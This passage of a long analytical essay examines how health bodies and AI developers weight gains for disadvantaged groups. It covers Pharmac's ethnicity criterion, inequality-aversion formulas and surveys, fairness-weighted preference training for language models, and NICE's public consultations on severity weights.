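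Pharmac's *Record of the Diabetes Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that Māori and Pacific people bore six to seven times the burden of disease from type 2 diabetes, but received at least 54% fewer prescriptions than that burden would justify. Pharmac could find no other workable marker for their extra risk. It did not name South Asian people, who also have high rates of diabetes, because the evidence suggested that they were already getting medicines roughly in line with need. Its test therefore required both need and poor access.

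The shortcut seems to have increased uptake among the groups it named. In a study the advisers reviewed, 50.8% of eligible Māori patients and 48.8% of eligible Pacific patients started one of the new drugs within 18 months, compared with 36% to 41% in other ethnic groups. However, Māori and Pacific patients with heart or kidney problems, who had the most to gain, were no more likely to start than those without (47.1% compared with 48.9%). Some advisers suspected that doctors were ticking the ethnicity box instead of assessing the patient's risk.

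*SGLT2 inhibitor use and disparities in all-cause mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Chepulis, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,792 people who took empagliflozin with the same number of similar people who didn't. Death rates were 52% lower among Māori who took the drug, 49% lower among Pacific people and 33% lower among Europeans. These figures probably overstate the drug's effect, because the people on empagliflozin may have been getting better care in general. About 84% of them also took statins, compared with 74% of the others. The uncertainty ranges for Māori and Europeans also overlap. But the results don't support the idea that the shortcut sent the drug to people who couldn't benefit.

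The number of people who needed the ethnicity criterion to qualify is harder to establish. Pharmac estimated that 89% of Māori and Pacific people with type 2 diabetes would qualify on clinical grounds alone. But among patients taking the drug in the comparison by Chepulis and colleagues, only 59% of Māori and 52% of Pacific people had a record of heart or kidney disease, or of being at high risk of it. These figures cover different populations, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, people can meet a clinical criterion without having the test result that proves it, which was the original argument for making ethnicity a criterion.

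### "Need, not race"

In September 2024 New Zealand's new government told public agencies to prioritise services by "need, not race". The Cabinet Office's *Needs-based Service Provision* (2024) allows targeting by ethnicity but requires evidence of a disparity and of why general services can't fix it, an assessment of opportunity costs, and regular review. It also expects agencies to consider all other variables before automatically using ethnicity as a measure of need. *Ethnicity is an evidence-based marker of need* (Loring, Reid and colleagues, 2024), a reply in the New Zealand Medical Journal, argues that targeting services by ethnicity is good medical practice.

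Pharmac's diabetes advisers reviewed the criterion in June 2025 and concluded that the reasons for it remained valid and met the government's standard of evidence. In *Ethnicity Criteria Review Options* (2025), Pharmac's staff interpreted the instruction more narrowly, as requiring criteria that use clinical markers of health, and gave the board four options for removing ethnicity. Pharmac's *Access criteria policy* now rules out defining a target population by ethnicity or age.

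Pharmac's first proposed replacement, set out in *Proposal to amend the Special Authority access criteria for type 2 diabetes* (2026), would have removed ethnicity from the criteria and lowered the heart-risk threshold from 15% to 10% for everyone. Pharmac's board paper, *Proposal to proceed to consultation to amend the Special Authority Criteria* (2026), acknowledged that this might not reach everyone the old rule covered. The proposal drew nearly 1,900 submissions. In *Proposal to amend SA access criteria*, the general practitioners' college (RNZCGP) strongly opposed removing ethnicity, citing the barriers that Māori and Pacific patients face in getting standard care.

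Pharmac's *Decision to widen access for type 2 diabetes medicines* (2026) resolved much of the dispute by spending more. Since 1 September 2026, anyone whose diabetes stays poorly controlled on other funded drugs has been able to get empagliflozin, whatever their ethnicity or heart risk. Pharmac expects 14,000 people to benefit in the first year, on top of the 145,000 already using these medicines. It says everyone who qualified under the old rule still does.

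The new rule answers a fair objection. David Seymour, the minister responsible, complained that some patients who could benefit fell just short of the required diagnosis (Lynch, 2026, *Pharmac removes ethnicity rule for diabetes medicines*). Under the old criteria, a European patient with a 14% heart risk could be refused a drug that a Māori patient with the same risk and blood sugar would get. Pharmac's advisers had thought the clinical criteria might be too strict. But when Pharmac originally decided to fund the drug, it had ranked unrestricted access below other medicines awaiting funding, so the ethnicity rule rationed a drug that Pharmac wouldn't buy for everyone.

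Removing a group criterion is less generous when there isn't enough money to include everyone. New Zealand had been piloting free bowel cancer screening from age 50 for Māori and Pacific people, compared with 60 for everyone else. The government redirected the money set aside for this approach to lower the general age from 60 to 58. People already in the pilot kept their access, but a Māori person turning 50 elsewhere lost the prospect of being screened from that age and would have to wait until 58.

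Equal eligibility may not bring equal access. Te Ao Māori News' *Pharmac diabetes decision raises concerns over Māori and Pasifika access* (2026) describes a Māori and Pasifika woman who repeatedly said her diabetes medication was making her ill and was told to keep taking it. She found a treatment that worked after doing her own research and changing doctors. Pharmac observed in its original decision that access can be unequal even for medicines with no criteria. Some of its advisers feared that doctors would prescribe less to Māori and Pacific patients without the ethnicity criterion. Pharmac's *Equity policy* (2025) commits it to public reporting on equity. Comparing prescribing rates by ethnicity before and after September 2026 would show whether the advisers were right.

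### Showing effects by group in a model release

An AI developer could publish a similar breakdown with each new model without adopting a group weight. Suppose it trains two candidate models, A and B, with the same budget for raters but spends it differently on each. The table gives invented figures for how many fewer harmful mistakes each would make in a year than the current model. The minus sign means more mistakes.

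| Users asking in | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Hindi | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Bengali | −2,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 58,000 | 50,000 |

Compared with A, B leaves English speakers with 30,000 more mistakes and Hindi and Bengali speakers with 22,000 fewer. Choosing B therefore makes sense only if avoiding a mistake in Hindi or Bengali is worth at least 1.36 times as much as avoiding one in English. A developer that compared B only with the current model would miss this trade-off, because every group would appear to gain.

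The developer doesn't have to commit to 1.36 for future releases, but it should publish the figure and its reasons. Publishing them would meet the main objection to NICE's flexible threshold. If the developer later rejected a change that needed a weight of only 1.1, Bengali speakers could ask what had changed.

Publication would have to be automatic, because a developer that chose when to report results by group would have the same incentive as a drug company to report only the flattering ones. Producing these results would cost the developer less than it costs a drug company, because the developer can run both candidate models on the same test questions. Like NICE, the developer should justify its choice of groups and show how the results change under different assumptions, such as how many people in each group will use the model. The text of a question reveals its language but not the user's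 income, so results by deprivation would need a panel of volunteers who agree to share their postcodes.

New Zealand's experience is most useful for deciding where to look for problems. A developer that fixes whatever users complain about most will miss people who don't complain, much as a rule based on heart tests missed people nobody had tested. The developer could instead test the model in every language with more than a certain number of users. It would then need to check who benefits within each group. The average result for Bengali speakers could improve even if most of the gain went to students polishing essays, while people asking about insulin doses still got wrong answers.

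## Priority that grows with disadvantage

NICE's severity weight jumps from 1 to 1.2 once patients lose 12 QALYs, and a group weight stays the same however well the group is doing. Economists have a smoother alternative that gives a gain more weight the less its recipient already has. A number called inequality aversion sets how steeply the priority rises. It reflects how much total benefit a decision-maker would give up for a more equal distribution. NICE has declined to adopt such a number, but researchers have estimated it for health by surveying the public, and other researchers have begun to train language models with the same mathematics.

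### Atkinson's formula

The economist Anthony Atkinson devised the best-known version in 1970 to compare distributions of income. Suppose half a population can expect 60 years in full health and the other half 72, an average of 66. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent is the number of years that would be just as good as this split if everyone had it. With ε standing for inequality aversion, the formula is:

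(½ × 60^(1−ε) + ½ × 72^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

With more groups, each group's share of the population replaces the ½. The formula would divide by zero at ε = 1, so the square root of 60 × 72 replaces it there.

The formula also implies a weight, because a small gain for someone in the worse-off group raises the equivalent (72/60)^ε times as much as the same gain for someone in the better-off group.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Equally distributed equivalent | Weight on a gain to the worse-off group |
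|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 years | 1 |
| 1 | 65.7 years | 1.2 |
| 3 | 65.2 years | 1.7 |
| 10 | 63.5 years | 6.2 |

At an inequality aversion (ε) of 10, a decision-maker would give up 2.5 years of average health to remove the gap. As ε rises without limit, the equally distributed equivalent falls towards the worse-off group's 60 years, and only that group's health matters.

These weights shrink as the gap closes. If the worse-off group reached 66 years, the weight at an aversion of 10 would drop from 6.2 to 2.4, and at 72 years it would be 1. A fixed group weight would stay in place until someone noticed the improvement and repealed it. Cookson and colleagues point out that an aversion parameter implies weights for people with particular social characteristics only when combined with data on how much health those people have.

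Atkinson's version depends on the ratio between the groups. If both gained ten years, the gap would still be 12 years, but the weight at an aversion of 10 would fall to 4.9. A rival formula by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm depends on the absolute gap and would leave the weight unchanged. Choosing between the two formulas, like choosing between proportional and absolute shortfall, is a value judgment.

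### Estimates from surveys

In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told an online sample that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. After watching a video that encouraged them to think carefully, respondents made seven choices between two government programmes. Programme A always added seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B added three years for the richest and, at first, eight for the poorest, but the poorest group's gain shrank with each choice.

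The median answer among 244 usable responses gave an aversion of 10.95, which weights a small gain to the poorest fifth 6.95 times as heavily as the same gain to the richest. Someone with this level of aversion prefers B when B gives the poorest four years, but switches to A when B gives them three. That person would accept four fewer years for the richest fifth to get one more for the poorest.

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) used much the same questions, with an estimated 72 healthy years for the richest fifth and 58 for the poorest. The median aversion was 9.1. This is lower than the English figure, but it implies a slightly higher weight, 7.2, because the American gap is wider.

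The two medians look reassuringly close, but the answers behind them differ a great deal:

| View | England | US |
|---|---|---|
| Favours gains to the richest | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Maximises total health | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Gives extra weight to the poorest | 51.0% | 20.7% |
| Counts only gains to the poorest | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Would accept a smaller gain for the poorest to narrow the gap | 27.0% | 40.9% |

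Only 440 of the 965 Americans gave answers consistent enough to classify. Of those, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, so 65% never switched. Some of them probably hold extreme views, and others may have repeated the same answer to all seven questions without considering each one. The answer that became the national median was given by 35 of the 440, or 8%.

The questionnaire is also coarse in the range that matters most, where a small change in an answer greatly changes the weight. An American who found the programmes equally good when B gave the poorest four years would get a weight of 3.8. Someone who switched between four years and three would get 7.2, and someone who found them equal at three would get an infinite weight. No value of ε fits the people in the table's last row, who would let the poorest have less to bring the richest closer to them.

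Studies with other designs have produced different weights. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, covers 15 British studies, of which eight found aversion, two found none and five gave mixed results. The lowest implied weight is 1, meaning no priority, while one study puts the weight at 166 and another gives a range from 6.8 to infinity. Robson and colleagues suggest that the study that found 166 differed from theirs because it used face-to-face interviews, in which people may want to seem generous, had no video, and offered finer choices that let respondents express more extreme views. In two Spanish studies, the median respondent chose the pro-poor programme every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate a parameter.

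This spread can change a decision. Robson and colleagues apply their estimate to two ways of spending a fixed budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone gains 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, and concentrating on the most deprived gains 3,850. The targeted reminders are the better choice only if inequality aversion is above 8. The English and American medians are both above 8. Another British study in the review, which described the groups without mentioning wealth, found an aversion between 5.8 and 7.6, so reminding everyone would be the better choice under its estimate.

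A value for one good also doesn't carry over to another. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* cites Spanish evidence that people mind inequality in income more than inequality in health. Even for income, some experiments find an aversion close to zero and others find a much larger one, depending on how researchers ask. An AI developer therefore can't take 10.95 from the health literature and apply it to useful answers. Cookson and colleagues advise even health bodies against using the parameter as an algorithm. They recommend showing a committee how the result changes across a range of values, which makes the committee's judgement easier to see.

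### Training on the average and training for the worst served

Standard preference training in effect sets ε to zero. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that maximising any unweighted average is already a judgement about how value should be distributed, even if it looks neutral.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested how averaging preferences affects groups that disagree. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons predicted the three groups' choices 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they sorted the raters into clusters and trained a separate reward model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the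 best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

Every group gained in this experiment, the best-served by 7.3 points and the other two by 27.6 and 32.8. That was possible because each cluster had its own reward model, which avoids the trade-off between groups. The experiment also provides little evidence about small groups, because all three groups had 20 members, although Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served one the majority.

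When groups do have to share a model, the opposite extreme from averaging is max-min training, which tries to make the lowest group's score as high as possible. This corresponds to an infinite ε. MaxMin-RLHF, an early version for language models from 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group, then updates the language model at each step using only the reward model of the group that is currently worst served.

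*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares averaging and a max-min rule with its own compromise between them, also called APPA. In the paper's federated set-up, each group keeps its data private and sends back only scores for the model's answers. APPA gives every group some weight, but gives more to groups whose scores have been low so far. A group with a running score of 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.8. When the scores are almost equal, APPA reverts to a plain average.

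In one of their tasks, models ranked the answers to survey questions as a typical group would. The groups were either countries or sections of American society. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the worst-served group's score, both from 0 to 1.

| Model and groups | Averaging | Max-min | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
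| Llama, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Compared with averaging, max-min training raised the worst group's score in all six cases but lowered the average in three. The tradeoff was clearest for the Llama model on countries, where the worst group's score rose by 0.014 and the average fell by 0.075. In a second task, where models estimated what share of a group would choose each answer, the worst group sometimes scored slightly lower under max-min than under averaging. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning can stall when training ignores every group but one.

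APPA usually did better than averaging on both counts. For Gemma on US groups, however, it raised the worst score by 0.006 but lowered the average by 0.015, and some groups scored higher under averaging. The headline 28% improvement for the worst-served group comes from Gemma on countries, and it also compares APPA with averaging. The worst score there was 0.434 before any of this training. A first stage, which trained the model on each question's most common answer, cut it to 0.329, and averaging then raised it only to 0.359. Compared with the original model, APPA's improvement was 6%.

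### Dividing a labelling budget

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose a level of aversion between these extremes and applied it to an earlier stage of training. In their setting, a developer wants to know which of two answers each person prefers, but can ask about only a fifth of the comparisons and uses a language model's guesses for the rest. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, so the choice of whom to ask affects whose preferences the training data misrepresent.

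The method gives each person a utility, U, that measures how well the data represent them. Suppose the model thinks there is a 70% chance that someone prefers answer A. If they do, the error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If they prefer B, it is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. Asking them removes the error. U is 1 minus the person's average error, and welfare is the sum over everyone of:

w × (U + c)^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

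This adds a fixed priority w to Atkinson's approach, along with a small constant c, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.5. (They write ρ for 1 − ε and use ε for the constant.) Members of a group the developer has chosen to favour get a w that is γ times everyone else's. The value of buying one more label is roughly the product of the error it should remove, the person's w, and (U + c)^−ε, which is larger for people the data represent badly.

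The small model's error is unknown until a label is collected, so the method, called WAPA, estimates it using predictions from three larger models. If the small model puts the chance of A at 90% and the larger models' average is 30%, the expected error is 0.57. If their average is also 90%, the expected error is 0.09 and the label is less valuable. WAPA collects the most valuable label, updates that person's utility and repeats until the budget runs out.

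Ding and colleagues prove that this produces the highest estimated welfare the budget allows. Each further label for the same person adds less than the last, so choosing the best label available never rules out a better one later. But the proof covers only estimated welfare. If the larger models share the small model's errors about a group, labels for that group will look unnecessary and the method won't collect them.

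Most of the experiments used Roleplay, a set of invented people, or personas, with written profiles. Ding and colleagues focused on four collections, named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, each with 67 to 77 personas and over 600 comparisons per persona. The favoured group was a random tenth of the personas. The rival methods chose labels at random, where the small model was least certain, where the larger models disagreed, or by one of two published techniques. These are some of the results for the African collection, with utility multiplied by 100:

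| How the method chose its labels | All personas | Worst-served tenth | Favoured tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Where larger models disagreed (γ = 2, ε = 6) | 87.4 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| WAPA with no priorities (γ = 1, ε = 0) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA with both priorities (γ = 2, ε = 6) | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Best possible, knowing every answer (γ = 2, ε = 6) | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

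WAPA beat every rival method on all three measures in all four collections. But most of that advantage came from its better estimates of error, since the version with no priorities did almost as well or better for everyone outside the favoured group. With both priorities turned on, the favoured group, which had seven members here, gained about 4 points. These figures imply that the other 70 personas lost nearly 0.6 points each on average. The worst-served tenth lost 0.4 points, although the inequality term was supposed to help them.

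The group priority caused that loss. When Ding and colleagues doubled it and left ε at zero, the favoured tenth gained 9 to 10 points and took more than a third of the labels. Those labels were enough to cover about two-thirds of that group's comparisons, and the rest were enough for only around 15% of everyone else's. Raising ε to 6 then returned 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-served tenth and reduced the favoured group's gain to about 4 points. Without any group priority, the same increase in ε helped the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points.

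Even an aversion of 6 gives the worst-served tenth little extra weight here, because there was little inequality before anyone bought labels. The African personas averaged 0.82 and the worst-served tenth 0.77. With the constant of 0.5 added to both, the worst-served tenth's implied weight is only 1.25 times an average persona's, well below the favoured group's 2.

Ding and colleagues also tested the selection method on OpinionQA, a dataset of real Americans' answers to opinion surveys, where the model's guesses were much worse and more unequal. In the Midwest, the average score was 0.43 and the worst-served tenth scored 0.24, so the same ε implies a weight of 3.9. Turning on both priorities raised the worst-served tenth's score by 0.9 to 3.3 points in the four regions and lowered the average across everyone by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The effect of a given ε can therefore range from almost none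 to large, depending on the dataset.

### When aversion overrides group weights

The two priorities can conflict, and Ding and colleagues prove that the inequality term always outweighs the group weight if ε is large enough. For example, a favoured user might have a utility of 0.8 and another user 0.6, with a label helping each equally. If we ignore the constant, the favoured user counts double because of the group weight. The other user counts (0.8/0.6)^ε times as much because they are worse off, which is 1.8 when ε is 2 and 2.4 when ε is 3. The label therefore goes to the favoured user when ε is 2 and to the other user when ε is 3. Even if the group weight were 100, the label would go to the other user when ε is 17.

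The general theorem assumes that exactly one way of spending the budget gives the worst-served person the highest possible utility. When ε is large enough, the formula selects that allocation whatever the group weights are. With the numbers of personas and comparisons in these experiments, the condition in the proof would require an ε in the thousands. At realistic values, a developer that uses both ε and group weights has to check which one is deciding the outcome.

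### From better data to a better model

Ding and colleagues then trained the small model, Qwen3-4B, on the completed data. On new comparisons for the North American personas, a version trained only on guesses scored 83.4 and one trained only on true labels scored 84.8. WAPA, with true labels for a fifth of the comparisons, scored 84.5. Across the four collections, for both familiar and unfamiliar personas, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between the scores from guesses and those from true labels. The best alternative method recovered 50% to 59%.

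The percentages are large partly because the gap was less than 2 points. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was more than 6 points. WAPA gained more points there, about 2, but closed only 28% to 33% of the gap. Besides its labels, WAPA also needed the larger models to process about 510 million tokens (fragments of text) to produce their second opinions on Roleplay.

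The group priority had almost no effect on the trained model. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared settings, doubling it with ε at zero lowered the favoured group's score by 0.1, even though this made the group's training data much more accurate. With ε at 6, doubling it raised the score by 0.05 in one collection and left it unchanged in the other. Labels from one persona may teach the model about similar ones, which would spread the benefit. Differences this small could also be due to chance. Either way, a developer that spends more on a group's labels can't assume the group will get a better model.

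### Putting the worst-off first at any cost

Max-min is attractive because nobody can complain that the developer sacrificed them to people who were already better served. But it sets no limit on what others must give up. Under max-min, one extra healthy day for the poorest fifth would outweigh ten extra healthy years for everyone else. Only about 4% of people surveyed in either country held the max-min view.

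Max-min also ignores how many people are in each group. In the earlier three-question example, following the majority gave each majority member 6 and each minority member −1. The max-min model would give both 4.25. If the minority is 20 users out of 100, the majority loses 140 in total and the minority gains 105, which many people would accept. If the minority is one user out of 100, the max-min model is the same, but the other 99 lose about 173 in total so that one person can gain 5.25.

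With groups that small, the lowest score may not belong to a disadvantaged person. A rater who answers at random will agree with any model about half the time, so training cannot improve their score. A max-min rule would still prioritize raising that score over improving anyone else's. The more finely a developer divides its users, the more likely the lowest score is to be an artifact of measurement.

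The rule makes more sense when the worst outcome is a serious harm, such as a lethal drug dose. Even then, a floor can protect people with less loss to the majority, because the developer can stop raising the minimum once everyone is above the floor. In the three-question example, each majority member lost 0.33 under the coin-toss floor, compared with 1.75 under max-min.

### What simulated users leave out

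Roleplay's personas are invented, and a language model supplied their preferences. The "human" labels that WAPA collects are therefore one model's idea of what, say, a Kenyan teacher would like, and the scores measure how well a second model learned to reproduce it. If the first model relied on stereotypes, a high score would mean that the second had learned them. APPA has a similar weakness, because its target for each group was another model's prediction of the group's survey answers.

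Personas also behave more predictably than people. They don't disagree with their own profiles, give up on a model that serves them badly, or lower their expectations as the night cleaners might. Ding and colleagues did ask 13 people to rank written answers, and on average they ranked WAPA's about level with those of a model trained on all the true labels. But the raters were judging whether an answer suited the persona described to them, rather than whether it helped with a problem of their own.

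A bigger difference is that default behaviour is the same for people who want different things, whereas Ding and colleagues gave their model each persona's full profile, so it could answer each one differently. The personas competed only for labels. We also can't infer from models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters how a much larger one, trained partly on written rules, would divide the gains and losses. Even between Qwen and Llama, the share of the gap that WAPA recovered fell by more than half.

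A developer can still use the formula to examine a particular change. In the earlier example, wrong answers about medicines fall from 60 to 40 per thousand in Bengali and rise from 10 to 11 in English, where people ask 25 times as many questions. If the developer measures correct answers, Bengali speakers start at 940 per thousand and English speakers at 990. The change is then worth making only if inequality aversion is above about 5.5.

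That figure depends heavily on whether the developer counts right or wrong answers. English speakers get only 5% more right answers, so an aversion of 1 gives Bengali speakers a weight of 1.05. But Bengali speakers get six times as many wrong answers, and a rule based on that ratio would give them a weight of 6. The developer would do better to publish the minimum weight of 1.25 worked out earlier, which is the same either way. It could then use the formula to commit in advance to reducing the priority as Bengali answers improve, which a fixed weight can't do.

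## Where the public's values enter

A figure for inequality aversion turns a view about fairness into a weight, so someone has to decide whose view to use. Michael Rawlins, NICE's chairman in 2008, thought the values should broadly be the public's. In the foreword to the NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), he wrote that NICE's advisers were well qualified to judge science but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their social values on the NHS.

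There are two main ways to find out the public's values. Surveys measure what many people think, usually within a few minutes of first hearing the question, while deliberative panels show what a small number of people think after they have heard evidence and argued about it. Deciding what to do is a separate step, and NICE has never left it to the public. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that the values in NICE's decisions are ultimately the ones its board endorses, with public views as one influence among several.

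### The Citizens Council and its advice

NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002. The council's roughly 30 members reflected the demography of England and Wales, served for three years and met twice a year. NICE published each council report for comment before its board discussed it.

In June 2006 NICE asked the Council whether its guidance should concentrate on improving everyone's health, even at the risk of widening the gap between social classes, or on the most disadvantaged, even if the population as a whole gained little. *Inequalities in Health* (Watts, 2006) reports that 15 members chose the most disadvantaged, 10 chose the whole population and one had no firm preference. Earlier in the same meeting, members had divided credits among seven health programmes, such as drug education and smoke alarms for council houses. When asked what had guided their choices, only five said they had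 tried to reduce inequality. Most had backed whatever they thought would work best overall. The same people could therefore appear to favour either total health or equality, depending on whether they were choosing a programme or a principle.

In early 2008 the Council considered whether NICE should take severity into account. At the start, 20 of the 26 members present thought it should, but only six were ready to say how. Those six split evenly between building severity into the QALY and leaving it to committees' judgement. By the end, 24 members thought NICE should consider severity, and all 24 wanted to leave it to committees' judgement. They pointed out that the QALY already reflects severity to some extent, and they feared that an extra weight would make decisions harder to understand. They specifically didn't want a mathematical formula.

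NICE accepted the Council's advice to consider severity but rejected its advice against using a formula. Within a year it had adopted the end-of-life weight, which it replaced in 2022 with the weights of 1.2 and 1.7. The Council's worry about transparency is a weak argument against these weights, because leaving severity to a committee's judgement only hides the weight. But NICE had asked directly about a formula, and everyone who supported considering severity gave the same answer. A body that departs from such clear advice ought to explain why.

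Other advice has had mixed results too. In the NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008), 22 members backed paying more than the usual limit when the patients are children, and 23 when NHS negligence caused the illness. NICE has no standard weight for either. In 2014 the Council reported on trade-offs between equity and efficiency. Craig (2014) quotes NICE's then chairman as promising that the conclusions would inform the agency's guidelines on value judgements. The latest report in NICE's collection dates from November 2015.

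### Ten hours on severe disease

NICE now runs a programme called NICE Listens, which recruits new people for each topic and hires an outside firm to lead the discussion. In 2025 it held a dialogue on severe disease to find out whether the public agreed with the severity weights and why.

The firm, The Social Agency, recruited 30 people using quotas for age, sex, ethnicity, income, disability and type of area. NICE reports that 23 of them completed all four workshops, which took ten hours in total between July and September. Participants learned how QALYs work, questioned experts who disagreed with each other, and met two members of a NICE committee. They then acted as a committee themselves. The sample was meant to capture a range of views, not to match the population statistically, and a few participants thought it leaned towards older people and women.

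Most participants accepted from the start that severe conditions deserve some priority. Learning about opportunity cost changed their views most. Hardly any had realised that when NICE approves a treatment, the NHS has to find the money from other care. Many then became less comfortable with extra weight for severe conditions, and concluded that NICE should use it rarely and only for treatments that work very well. They were also surprised that NICE doesn't know which patients lose out, and some doubted that it could make an ethical decision without knowing.

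The participants' scores for four imaginary treatments did not follow NICE's formula. They gave the highest average score to a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, which affects babies and young children and would qualify for a weight of 1.7. They gave the lowest to a pancreatic cancer treatment that added two months of life, mostly for people over 70, even though it would qualify for a weight of 1.2. Many scored an asthma treatment fairly high because it would help so many people, although it would get no extra weight. NICE's weight depends on how much health patients stand to lose, but the participants also cared about how much each patient would gain and how many people would benefit.

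They struggled to assess the numbers themselves. They found the cutoffs and the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary, and could discuss changes only as higher or lower. Some asked why there was no sliding scale. Some wanted NICE to raise its ordinary threshold instead, which would have increased the opportunity costs that worried them.

Most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups. A few objected in principle to treating groups differently. More feared a public backlash, and several thought social inequality should be handled by other parts of government. A small number of younger participants from ethnic minorities disagreed strongly and called such a weight essential to fair health care. NICE acknowledges that anti-immigration protests at the time may have influenced the discussion.

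NICE announced no immediate change to the severity weights. In its response, it recommended exploring whether age, effects on carers and the burden on the NHS should count, and whether treatments that prevent severe disease should qualify. It also recommended research into how opportunity costs fall on different social groups. Ten of the 20 participants who filled in the final questionnaire thought their input would make a difference to NICE's decisions on severity.

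### Asking 990 people to trade patients

A year earlier, the Office of Health Economics had put some of the same questions to a much larger sample. The drug companies' trade body, ABPI, paid for the work and has an interest in more generous weights. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, used a method called the person trade-off:

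1. Respondents see two groups of 100 patients aged 45. One group will lose 20% of its future health without treatment, and the other will lose more, for example 75%. Treatment gives every patient the same benefit, equivalent to 2 QALYs, but the health system can treat only one group.
2. If a respondent chooses the sicker group, the number of patients in the other group goes up and the respondent chooses again.
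3. The process continues until the respondent has no preference. Someone who finds 100 of the sicker patients and 150 of the others equally deserving has given the sicker patients a weight of 1.5.

Each respondent did this for six levels of severity. The table's last column shows the weight NICE would give based on proportional shortfall alone.

| Share of future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight |
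|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

In a separate question, respondents on average thought a condition became severe at a loss of 48% and very severe at 64%, well below NICE's cutoffs of 85% and 95%. Hayes and colleagues conclude that NICE's weights start at too high a level of severity and are too low at almost every level.

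The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. NICE also uses absolute shortfall, which Hayes and colleagues couldn't compare because NICE discounts future health and their survey did not. A 45-year-old with 30 healthy years ahead who loses 75% of that health, spread evenly over time, loses about 14 discounted QALYs, which is enough for NICE to apply a weight of 1.2.

The sample was also better educated than the population. In the sample, 61% had a higher education, compared with 34% in the census, and almost none had left school without qualifications, compared with 18% in the census. The sample matched the population fairly well by age and sex, though it included few people over 75.

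The size of the weights also depends on the order of the questions. In pilot interviews that began with mild conditions and worked up, many people reached the maximum weight when the conditions were only moderately severe. Hayes and colleagues therefore began with the most severe condition and worked down, which kept later answers below earlier ones. They regard the opposite order as equally valid and expect that it would have produced higher weights. Because the weights depend on this choice, they can't settle whether NICE should use 1.2 or 1.5. The finding that concern begins well below an 85% loss is better supported, because two different kinds of question produced it. The later journal article, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), is more cautious than the original report and calls for further research to confirm the interpretation,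 particularly with older and younger patients.

### Did the public want the end-of-life weight?

The evidence is mostly against it. Participants in the dialogue preferred the severity weights to the end-of-life weight they replaced, and they were unhappy that a third of the cases in which NICE had applied the new weights still involved terminal or incurable cancers. Many thought people close to death would rather have good palliative care than a few more weeks. In the survey, 46% of respondents rejected the idea that a patient who will die sooner is always more severely ill, and 32% accepted it. The median weight also fell slightly for patients who stood to lose 95% of their future health. Hayes and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted whether a small gain would do much for someone that ill.

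None of this tested the old rule, which applied at any age. The dialogue didn't cover the rule's 24-month limit on life expectancy or define "end of life", and participants used the phrase for old age as well as terminal illness. Their main example was an older patient who would gain two months, less than the three the rule required. They might have felt differently about a 40-year-old parent who would gain a year. Several also wanted NICE to ask dying patients what they would choose, instead of relying on what healthy people assume.

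### When a panel and a survey disagree

The survey supports giving extra weight to more conditions, while the dialogue supports using it less often, partly because people were answering different questions. Survey respondents compared two groups of patients they could see, with an identical benefit for each. Dialogue participants spent hours considering patients whom nobody can identify and treatments that varied in how well they worked. They might well have answered the survey's person trade-off questions in a similar way. Survey respondents also recognised the trade-off, since 61% agreed that spending more on severe conditions leaves less for others. But 60% wanted the NHS to be willing to spend more on severely ill patients, and 65% thought a health system should produce as much health as possible, whoever receives it, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.

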